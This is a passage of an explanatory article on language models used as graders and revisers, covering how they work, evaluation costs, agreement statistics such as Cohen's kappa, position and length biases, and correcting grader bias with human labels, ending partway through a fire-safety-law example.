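# Using a stronger language model to grade and revise outputs: reliability, subsampling and cost

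## What are model graders and revisers, and why are they used?

A model grader is a language model that scores the outputs of other language models, or picks the better of two. Researchers also call it an LLM judge, or LLM-as-a-judge. A reviser is a language model that corrects or improves another model's output. Researchers use both mainly for open-ended work such as advice, essays or long reports, where no simple program can check the answer and human checking is slow and expensive. The grader or reviser is usually stronger than the evaluated model, the one whose outputs are being tested.

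### One answer, from prompt to claim

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of most of the procedure. The first question is what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds, and the follow-up is a request for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B writes "increasing the money supply" three times in slightly different wordings, while Vicuna-13B writes three short paragraphs, on interest rates, inflation and employment. The grader, GPT-4, receives the whole conversation and picks Vicuna, explaining in writing that LLaMA's answer is repetitive and lacks clear examples while Vicuna's is "relevant and accurate".

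But Vicuna's answer wrongly says that the Fed's bond purchases may push up interest rates on mortgages and car loans. Buying bonds raises their price, which normally pushes rates down. GPT-4's verdict doesn't mention this mistake. GPT-4 probably still chose the right winner, since LLaMA's answer is nearly empty, but it was wrong to praise Vicuna's answer for accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues only graded the answer. If they had added a reviser, it would have received the same conversation with an instruction to improve the answer. A good reviser would have reversed the interest-rate claim and left most of the rest unchanged, but one with the same blind spot as GPT-4 might have improved the wording without correcting the error.

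A single verdict is weak evidence of which model is better, so researchers average many. The benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts) in this example, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions. Suppose model B beats model A on 46 questions and loses on 34. Its win rate is 57.5%, and a paper or product page then states that B is the better model. That claim depends on which questions the test contained, what each model happened to write, and the grader.

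### The forms of grading

Before 2023, automatic scoring of free text mostly meant measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the overlap between an output and a reference text. These measures work poorly for questions with many good answers. Multiple-choice benchmarks could barely distinguish chat assistants from the untuned models they were built on, although users strongly preferred the assistants. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human voters, and found that it agreed with the voters about as often as they agreed with each other. This was the first systematic study of the idea, though others were trying it at the same time.

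The bond example uses pairwise choice, in which the grader compares two answers to one prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models, so 10 models make 45 pairings and 40 make 780. Graders also tend to favour an answer because of its position, often the first. Zheng and colleagues therefore called the grader twice for each pair, which doubles the grading cost, and swapped the order the second time. They counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

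In single-answer grading, the grader reads one answer at a time and scores it, say from 1 to 10. Adding a model to the comparison requires only one more set of scores. Zheng and colleagues warn that these scores can miss small differences between two models and are likely to shift more than pairwise results if a different model does the grading.

A grader can also compare the output with a reference answer. This can help in arithmetic, where GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to elementary problems it could solve when asked directly. In a small test of 20 gradings, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the ordinary prompt and 3 times when the prompt included a reference solution.

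A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, often yes-or-no ones. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks new models, includes a rubric grading prompt that requires the grader to cite evidence from the submitted work and forbids partial credit. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria across 100 tasks, and an attempt counts only if it passes every criterion for its task. This rule magnifies small grading errors. If a grader wrongly failed 2% of criteria, independently of each other, a flawless answer with 13 criteria would fail about 23% of the time.

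Rubrics and reference answers move knowledge out of the grader and into the benchmark, where human experts can supply it. That matters most for the newest models, because nobody has a clearly stronger model to grade them with. Artificial Analysis still uses GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to grade HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Its current benchmarks mix the forms freely:

| Benchmark | Items | Runs per item | How the output gets its score |
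|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | Grader checks the answer against a reference |
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 1 | Rubric score, adjusted for length |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | Rubric, every criterion must pass |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | Software tests plus a rubric |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | 220 | 1 | Pairwise choice by a panel of graders |

Where a program can do the checking, Artificial Analysis leaves the grader out. Terminal-Bench, for example, runs a test suite on the finished work.

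### Three uses of a revision

The most direct use of a reviser is to deliver its revised text as the answer. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a first answer, then writes feedback on it and uses the feedback to rewrite it. The feedback and rewriting repeat for up to four rounds, and the user gets the last version. The prompts ask the model to identify a concrete fault and a concrete remedy. In one example, the model first writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. Its feedback is that the program is slow and could use the formula N(N+1)/2, which the rewrite does. The same model does every step, so the gains that Madaan and colleagues report cannot come from a stronger model's knowledge. When a stronger model does the rewriting, gains can come from its knowledge, and a score for the final text then reflects both models.

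Revisions can also serve as training data. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer, and revises it. Anthropic's researchers then trained the original model further on the revised answers, so that it would produce similar answers at the first attempt. The only human oversight came through a short list of written principles, the "constitution". *Constitutional AI* gives several motives for the method, including finding out whether AI systems can help supervise other AI systems and avoiding the need to collect new human labels each time developers change the objective. A reviser's error is more serious in training data than in a delivered answer, because training can spread it to prompts the reviser never saw.

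The third use of revision is to help with grading. An open question has many good answers, so a grader with a fixed reference answer can penalise a good output merely for being different. On story writing, GPT-4's scores agreed less well with human ratings when it was given references written by people than when it had no reference. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead has a reviser improve the output, and the grader then scores the original using the improved version as the reference. To compare two answers, the method picks one at random for revision and shows the reviser the other as guidance. The user never sees the revised text. With GPT-4 as both reviser and grader, average accuracy on three sets of human preferences was about three points higher than when grading with no reference.

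### What an evaluation costs

The cost of an evaluation is the number of items times the cost of generating and grading one answer, plus the cost of any human labels. Human labels are people's verdicts on outputs, which researchers use as the standard for checking the grader. Repeating the evaluation multiplies the generation and grading costs by the number of runs.

PaperBench tests whether an AI agent can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), generating the replications with OpenAI's o1, now an old model, cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in total. Grading them with the smaller o3-mini cost $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, about twice the cost of generation.

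For newer models, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that one run of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, cost about $2,200 with Claude Fable 5. As of June 2026, that was the highest cost the company had recorded for any model on this test. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports an average cost of $6.24 per task for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. The choice of model to evaluate can affect the budget far more than anything else. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported costs of $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.25 for Claude Fable 5 on an earlier version of the index.

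Grading short outputs is much cheaper than grading in PaperBench. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests video graders, had 17 graders score 630 pairs each for $340 in total, or about 3 cents per verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for $82 of that, while one small open model cost under $2. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text. For rough planning, *Every Eval Ever* (2026) assumes that a grader adds 60% to the number of tokens an evaluation uses.

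Repeated runs tend to push evaluations over budget. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for single runs of 9 models across 9 benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that doing each run eight times would cost about $320,000.

Subsets are appealing because running a tenth of the items cuts generation and grading to about a tenth. The items can be drawn by chance (a random subset) or picked by an algorithm because they should predict the score on the full test set (a selected subset). *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) lists the added costs of selection: building the subset, refreshing it as models change, and doing extra runs when two models are nearly tied. Fewer model calls therefore don't necessarily mean a lower total cost.

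### Chance error and bias

Model B won 46 of 80 comparisons, or 57.5%. Another 80 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different share, and the standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For a share p measured on n items, it is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.575 × 0.425/80), or 5.5 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured win rate, in this case from 46.7% to 68.3%. If researchers repeated the test many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true win rate. This interval includes 50%, so the result is compatible with the two models being equally good. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

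The formula is an approximation, and a poor one for small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to recommend better methods for tests with fewer than 100 items. It also cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

Grader bias is a systematic gap between the grader's average score and the average human label. Unlike chance error, it does not shrink as the number of questions grows. Suppose people would split their votes evenly between A and B, but the grader picks B 57.5% of the time because B writes longer answers. The bias is 7.5 points. Increasing the sample from 80 questions to 8,000 cuts the standard error to a tenth, about 0.55 points, and narrows the interval to between 56.4% and 58.6%, which now excludes the true value of 50%. The bias can't be detected from the grader's scores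 alone, so someone has to compare them with human labels.

### Four sources of error

A reported score can be inaccurate because of the choice of items, random variation in outputs and grades, grader bias, or disagreement among people.

The choice of items matters because any benchmark is a sample of the tasks people care about, and a subset is a sample of that sample. A paired comparison, which tests both models on the same items, cancels out difficulty that affects both models equally, but the items may still happen to suit one model better.

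Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when a task counts only if the agent succeeds in all eight runs. Grades also vary between runs, though an average over many grades can be steady. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, found that its measure of grading accuracy varied by no more than 0.6% across three runs, so it ran each grader only once to save money.

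Changing the grader gives a rough idea of how large grader bias is. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders on three of its benchmarks with a single newer model, which it chose for strong agreement with human judgement. Most models' scores on the overall index changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The same update introduced a new version of another benchmark, so the new grader may not explain all of that gain. Swapping graders also does not reveal a bias that both share. Artificial Analysis spreads some of its grading across models from three companies to reduce any advantage a grader might give to its own family.

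Human labels are an imperfect standard for judging a grader because people disagree. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, human voters agreed with one another on roughly four comparisons in five. On the rest, the "correct" label depends on who was asked, and a grader that sides with one expert is wrong according to the other. Collecting several labels per item and taking a majority vote makes the standard more stable, but costs several times as much.

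## How closely do model graders agree with people?

Recent graders often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. The best graders do very well when an answer is plainly right or wrong. Agreement is lower on matters of taste, and it varies in specialist fields and agent work, where human labels are scarce. The figures are easy to misread because different measures of agreement give very different numbers for the same verdicts, and many validation studies use a few dozen items.

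### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which the grader and the human label coincide. Suppose a person and a grader each mark the same 100 answers as good or bad:

| | Grader: good | Grader: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: good | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Person: bad | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If a model grader and a person both call 70 of 100 answers good and both call another 10 bad, their agreement rate is 80%. But if the person called 80 of the answers good in total, a grader that called every answer good without reading it would also reach 80%.

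Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with p_e, the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own proportions of "good" and "bad" but handed out the labels at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the table, the two raters would both say "good" by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers and both say "bad" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement, p_e, is 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The grader that calls everything good gets a kappa of 0. If half the answers were good and the raters still agreed on 80% of all answers, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. By a common convention, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, and higher values are almost perfect.

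Neither measure shows which way the grader errs. In the table, its 20 mistakes cancel out, so it rates 80% of answers as good, the same share as the person. If all 20 mistakes had been in the same direction, the agreement rate would still be 80%, but the grader's share of good answers would be off by 20 points.

For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a grader scores every answer exactly one point lower than people do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs but never match them. This difference doesn't affect how models rank, but it can change whether a model passes a fixed threshold. The intraclass correlation is stricter and falls when one rater is consistently harsher.

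A correlation across models also tends to be higher than one across single items, because averaging over many items removes much of the noise. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on the legal tasks of a magistrate, four graders ranked the models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. *Magis-Bench* takes this as a sign that the graders respond to real differences in quality, but a bias shared by all four could also produce matching rankings.

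Test-retest reliability measures whether a grader gives the same verdict when it sees the same item again. A grader that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable by this measure.

### People as the yardstick

Disagreement among people limits how often any grader can agree with them. If two experts agree on 70% of either-or choices, a grader's average agreement with the two can't exceed 85%, because it can match only one of them on the other 30%. An agreement rate of 80% would be excellent on that task but poor on one where the experts agree 98% of the time.

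*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tests whether graders agree with people as closely as people agree with one another. Three trained annotators and 54 graders scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing each with a reference answer. In the first step, 36 graders reached the required correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The second step compared a grader's average kappa with the annotators to the annotators' kappa with one another, which was 0.801. Han and colleagues added this step because correlation doesn't detect a grader that is consistently too harsh. In their hypothetical example, a grader that scores every answer 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

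A grader counted as "human-like" if its kappa was within one standard deviation of the average human kappa, and as "super-consistent" if it was more than one standard deviation above that average. Twenty-seven graders passed, 23 as human-like and four as super-consistent.

The kappas are more useful than the categories. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. The human average also changes depending on which grader is added to the group. As a result, GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while a smaller open model with 0.804 counts as super-consistent. With about 2,000 items, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so most of the graders near the top are too close to rank.

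The human figure of 0.801 is also specific to this task. The annotators had a reference answer and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before they could start. People agree much less when they choose the answer they prefer.

A grader can even agree with individual people more often than those people agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of 10 pairs of reports written by automated research systems. The grader, GPT-5.5, matched an individual expert's verdict 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. This can happen when a grader follows the consensus without any one person's quirks. For example, if each expert independently reaches a common verdict 70% of the time, two experts agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, but a grader that always gives the common verdict agrees with each of them in 70%. With only 10 pairs,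 though, the 95% interval around the grader's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the grader may be no better than a typical expert.

### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest validation so far in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 graders made by nine companies. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could. Graders allowed to reason may do better than these results suggest.

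The three benchmarks differ in what a "correct" verdict means. The labels in MT-Bench are people's preferences between two chat answers. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, on subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. Averaging the results for the 21 graders gives:

| Benchmark | Items | Mean agreement rate | Mean kappa | Range of kappa |
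|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 83% | 0.44 | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 79% | 0.55 | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 91% | 0.81 | 0.62–0.90 |

Norman and colleagues emphasise the gap between the two measures, which averages 39 points on MT-Bench, and conclude that raw agreement badly overstates how well graders distinguish between answers. Raw agreement does overstate this ability, but about half of the MT-Bench gap seems to come from comparing different sets of items.

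The agreement rate excludes every item that the human called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues never state this, but they explain their kappas by assuming three labels (first answer, second answer and tie) and a chance agreement of about one third. With that chance agreement, an agreement rate of 85% would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. They report about 0.48. An 85% agreement rate would give that kappa only if chance agreement were about 71%, which is far too high for three fairly balanced labels. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to an agreement rate of about 65%, which is plausible if ties are included.

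Agreement is also higher in other studies when ties are excluded. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of personalised emotional support, cites the original MT-Bench work, where human voters agreed with one another on about 63% of comparisons with ties and 81% without. In the study's own comparisons, pairs of graders agreed on 66% to 76% of items with ties and 82% to 91% without.

A fair comparison of agreement rate and kappa uses the same items for both. With ties excluded, chance agreement would be about 50%, so the graders' mean agreement rate of 83% would give a kappa of about 0.66, which is 17 points lower. With ties included, the mean kappa of 0.44 implies an agreement rate of about 63%, a gap of 19 points. Either gap is about half the one Norman and colleagues report.

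Human voters also agreed with one another 63% of the time with ties included, so by the same arithmetic their kappa would also be about 0.44. The average grader therefore seems to have matched people on MT-Bench about as well as people match each other. Its "moderate" kappa mainly reflects how often people disagree about which chat answer is better, or whether either one is.

Balanced labels lower chance agreement when the grader and the person use the labels in similar proportions. Chance agreement is 68% for two labels split 80–20, 50% for two split evenly, and 33% for three split evenly. Norman and colleagues believe that balance raises chance agreement, and they also argue that this is why the gap between raw agreement and kappa is largest on MT-Bench. RewardBench is a further counterexample. Its labels were balanced too, because Norman and colleagues placed the preferred response first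 or second at random, yet it has the smallest gap. With two balanced labels, kappa equals 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the observed agreement, so the gap equals the disagreement rate. The gap is small on RewardBench because the graders make fewer mistakes there. They disagreed with the label on 9% of RewardBench items and 21% of JudgeBench items, close to the reported gaps of 10 and 24 points.

The random placement was still essential. RewardBench's usual software always puts the preferred response first. If a grader then picks that response 95% of the time, its observed agreement is 95%. Its chance agreement is also 95%, because the human label never varies, so its kappa is 0. Kappa can be as misleading as the agreement rate, so it helps to publish the full table of verdicts alongside both.

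Graders' rankings also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and 11 of the 21 graders moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on every benchmark. Some of this movement is noise, because neighbouring graders on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, while the standard error of each kappa is about 0.015. Llama's drop is too large to be noise, since it agreed with the JudgeBench labels only 66% of the time, compared with 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A grader that can predict which chat answers people will like is evidently not always good at spotting wrong proofs.

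### Position and length

To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often the first answer won. An unbiased grader would pick the first answer half the time. For the small model Qwen 3 8B, the share was 19 points away from half, the largest bias in the study, yet it also had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 12.5 points and a reliability of 0.988. At temperature 0, a model tends to repeat its verdicts, including its mistakes. Earlier work that Norman and colleagues cite found that graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

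A grader with a low average position bias can still give unstable verdicts, because it may favour the first answer on some items and the second on others. MiniMax M2.7 had an average bias of 2 points, but it changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench items when the order of the answers changed. Across the graders tested this way, the average share of changed verdicts was 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about 2% of their JudgeBench verdicts, while Qwen 3 8B changed 37%.

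*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test on JudgeBench, in which a grader had to pick the correct answer both before and after the two answers were swapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this on 87% of items and GPT-4o-mini on 36%, while guessing would give 25%. The seven graders ranked similarly on this test across six benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. Resistance to position effects thus seems to carry over between benchmarks better than overall agreement does.

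The evidence on length is more mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the grader's verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 graders), whereas studies from 2023 had found much larger length effects. But Norman and colleagues used a single grading prompt, and their correlation only shows whether longer answers win more often overall. It also doesn't hold quality constant, so a grader could still rate a weak answer higher because it is padded.

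Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether padding misleads graders by adding irrelevant text to the worse of two answers until it was about twice as long. They counted a success only if the grader picked the better answer both before and after the padding was added. On 245 hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 85% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 32% and GPT-4o 20%. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the researchers had chosen items that at least one of the seven graders got wrong, and a grader can fail such items for reasons unrelated to length.

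A second version of the same items, in which the researchers polished the style of the answers but kept the length similar, helps to separate the causes. Llama succeeded 74% of the time on this version, against 32% with padding, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85% on both. Padding itself therefore lowered Llama's score by about 42 points, although Llama had one of the smallest length correlations in the study by Norman and colleagues. So a near-zero correlation on ordinary answers is weak evidence that deliberate padding won't affect a grader's accuracy.

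### How agreement changes with the task

Stronger models make much better graders when there is a right answer. Norman and colleagues found that agreement with the JudgeBench labels rises from 67% for GPT-4o to 81% for GPT-5.4 and 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench, agreement for the same three models is 83%, 84% and 85%. A stronger model has little room to improve once a grader agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

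Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar contrast with numerical scores. Twelve graduate students and six model graders, mostly older models such as GPT-4o, rated 150 items from six benchmarks. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.91 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.86 for toxicity, but 0.58 for summaries and 0.52 for chat answers.

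The students agreed with each other on chat answers more than the graders did, but individual raters in both groups were not very consistent. The average of 12 students had a reliability of 0.90, against 0.63 for the average of six graders. Averages become more reliable as the group grows, so part of this gap comes from the larger number of students. Converting the figures to single raters gives about 0.43 for a student and 0.22 for a grader. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so the exact values are rough.

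*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used model graders. In the studies that checked their graders against experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied widely from task to task. Measured agreement also depends on how a study defines it. A grader scores at least as high when it only has to match any one of the experts as when it has to match the majority, and matching at least one gets easier as the number of experts grows.

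*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares graders with two clinically trained experts on 60 items of emotional support. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.80 for how far the reply soothed the user, 0.69 for how far it reframed the problem, and 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view. Two graders reached kappas between 0.63 and 0.72 against the average of the experts' scores. These are higher than the experts' 0.40 on endorsement, but an average of two experts is easier to match because it removes some of their individual variation. A fairer comparison is with lay raters, whose average score reached kappas of 0.41 to 0.53 against the same expert average. On these items, the graders were apparently a better substitute for experts than lay raters were.

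In other comparisons, graders agreed less with experts. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents plan scientific experiments, the grader's scores correlated at 0.41 and 0.54 with those of two experts, whose scores correlated at 0.73 with each other. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked graders whether passages picked out by software adequately explained the outcomes of human rights cases. Several graders reached kappas between 0.2 and 0.4 with a legal expert, but the sample was only 30 documents and the confidence intervals were too wide for the researchers to rely on those values. The graders also often disagreed with each other.

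These studies show that a grader's good result on general chat is a poor guide to how well it will match specialists. The studies used different graders, prompts and measures, so we can't conclude from them that medicine is easier to grade than law.

**Multi-step agent work.** An agent's work can go wrong at many points, so a grader has to follow the whole sequence. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 3,808 office-type tasks in which a model must plan a series of calls to software tools. Six graders scored each plan as 0, 0.5 or 1 on four aspects: the choice of tools, their inputs, their order, and whether the plan covered the whole request. A program scored the same aspects by comparing each plan with a reference plan.

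All six graders, whatever their size, reached an "alignment" of 77% to 82% with the program on hard requests when they weren't shown the reference plan. Alignment is 100% minus the average distance between the two scores, so it can be higher than the agreement rate. For example, a grader that gave 0.5 every time the program gave 1 would have an alignment of 50% without ever agreeing with the program.

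Verma and colleagues interpret the narrow range as a limit that stronger graders can't exceed. The limit may come partly from the test. They made requests harder by wording them more vaguely while keeping the same reference plan, and a vague request may have several good answers. The program also compares the order of the tools position by position, so it takes points off a plan for swapping two steps that could run in either order. When people checked 120 hard tasks, they agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores, but the grader that best matched the program was not the one that best matched people.

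Changes to the grading prompt had mixed effects. Asking the graders to reason step by step improved alignment by at most 0.3 points. A structured rubric improved it by as much as 6.5 points for one combination of grader and evaluated model. The rubric helped less for another combination, and for that second combination it lowered alignment on hard requests. Showing the graders the reference plan lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because the graders followed the reference too rigidly.

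### The grading scale

The scoring scale also affects agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues had students and model graders rate the same 150 items on three scales, allowing fractions on each. The intraclass correlation between people and model graders was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. They recommend 0 to 5 as the best scale overall.

The evidence for that recommendation is weak. With 150 items, each of these correlations has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so the 0-to-5 and 0-to-100 scales are practically tied. The 0-to-10 scale did worse overall, but it gave the best agreement on chat answers. Changing the temperature sometimes mattered as much as changing the scale. On the 0-to-10 scale, Llama's agreement with people varied between 0.69 and 0.75 depending on the temperature. The students were also slightly less consistent with each other on that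 scale, so the model graders may not be the only cause of the lower agreement.

The evidence is firmer that scores on different scales are not interchangeable. If scale didn't matter, a grader's score of 4 out of 5 would become about 80 out of 100. When the researchers converted all scores to a common range, each grader's scores for moral choices were nearly the same on all three scales, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.96. For chat answers the average was 0.74, and for the small model Mistral 7B it was 0.48. Anyone who changes the scale partway through a series of evaluations should regrade the old outputs too.

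### How many human labels support a kappa?

A kappa from a validation study is itself an estimate from a sample. If the items are independent, its standard error is roughly:

SE(κ) ≈ √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e)

Dividing by 1 − p_e makes kappa less precise than the agreement rate it comes from. With two balanced labels, the standard error doubles.

*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which models draft judgments for Chinese appeal cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 grades the drafts. Four legal experts reviewed 50 of the drafts. On whether the appeal court overturned the original ruling, the grader's kappa with the experts was 0.452. Yang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though the usual term for a kappa of that size is moderate. Half of the cases in the test set were reversals, so chance agreement was probably close to 50%. The kappa then implies that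 the grader and the experts agreed on about 73% of the cases, or roughly 36 of the 50. The kappa's standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27/50) / 0.5, or about 0.13, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.70, so the grader could be barely useful or quite good.

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse to help with research misconduct, includes a much larger check. Three people labelled 1,000 of the responses, and GPT-5.5, the main grader, had a kappa of 0.857 with their consensus. If about half of the responses were refusals, the standard error is about 0.016 and the 95% interval runs from 0.83 to 0.89. This standard error is about an eighth of the one for *AppellateGen*. Having 20 times as many items makes it about 4.5 times smaller, and the higher agreement accounts for the rest of the difference.

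Even this sample is too small to show which of the two graders Meguimtsop and colleagues tested agrees better with people, since Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar kappa of 0.868. But it is large enough to show that both agreed with the annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. Kappas ranged from 0.852 to 0.894 between pairs of annotators and from 0.804 to 0.922 between a grader and a single annotator. Deciding whether a response is a refusal is simpler than assessing a court judgment, so the difference between the two studies is weak evidence of which grader is better.

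Many checks are closer in size to the smaller one:

| Source | What it compares | Items | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meguimtsop and colleagues | Grader and human consensus | 1,000 | Kappa 0.857 | 0.83 to 0.89* |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Grader and one expert | 60 | Correlation 0.41 | 0.17 to 0.60* |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Two experts, on endorsement | 60 | Kappa 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
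| Yang and colleagues | Grader and experts | 50 | Kappa 0.452 | 0.20 to 0.70* |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Grader and individual experts | 10 | Agreement 68% | 54% to 80% |

*Approximate, calculated from the published result and the number of items.

Estimates of how well human experts agree with each other can be as uncertain as the grader's result. In *What Users Cannot See*, the experts' agreement on endorsement could be anywhere from barely above chance to quite good, which is too uncertain to judge a grader against. *Beyond Accuracy* has the same problem when its experts rank whole models. Their correlation with each other was 0.60, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.91.

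The formula also gives how many labeled items a useful check needs. For a kappa near 0.6 with two balanced labels, an interval of ±0.10 takes about 250 items and one of ±0.05 takes about 1,000. Unbalanced labels require more items. In the example at the start of this section, where 80% of answers are good, an interval of ±0.10 would take about 600.

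## Can a few human labels correct a biased grader?

A few hundred human labels can correct a biased grader if people label a random sample of the outputs under test. The labels show how far off the grader's average is, and simple formulas then remove that bias. The corrected score is less precise than the raw score seemed to be, because it includes the sampling error of the small human sample. Grading thousands more outputs does little to reduce that error. When the grader is no more accurate than the evaluated model, adding its scores helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels.

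The methods below treat human labels as correct. They move a score towards the labellers' standard, whatever that standard is.

### From true quality to raw score

Two numbers describe the errors of a grader that labels each output good or bad. Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that it labels good, and specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it labels bad. Suppose 50 of 100 outputs are good, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It labels 45 of the good outputs and 15 of the bad ones as good, so the raw score is 60%, ten points above the true 50%.

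In general, if θ is the true share of good outputs, the expected raw score p is:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives:

p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. If a grader has the same error rates on two models, subtracting their scores cancels the constant term, and the measured gap is J times the true gap. If J is 0.6, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6 points.

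The size and direction of the bias depend on how good the evaluated model is. The grader in the example overrates any model whose true score is below 75% and underrates any model above that. At 75%, it wrongly accepts 7.5 outputs in 100 and wrongly rejects another 7.5, so the errors cancel. So measuring the bias on one model and subtracting it from another model's score doesn't work.

### A strict grader and a lenient one

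Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law. GPT-4o graded each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the National Fire Agency's official reply. Two of the researchers then checked its grades for answers that GPT-4o itself had written:

| | Grader: correct | Grader: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 61.2% | 10.8% | 72.0% |
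| People: incorrect | 0.9% | 27.1% | 28.0% |
| Total | 62.1% | 37.9% | 100% |

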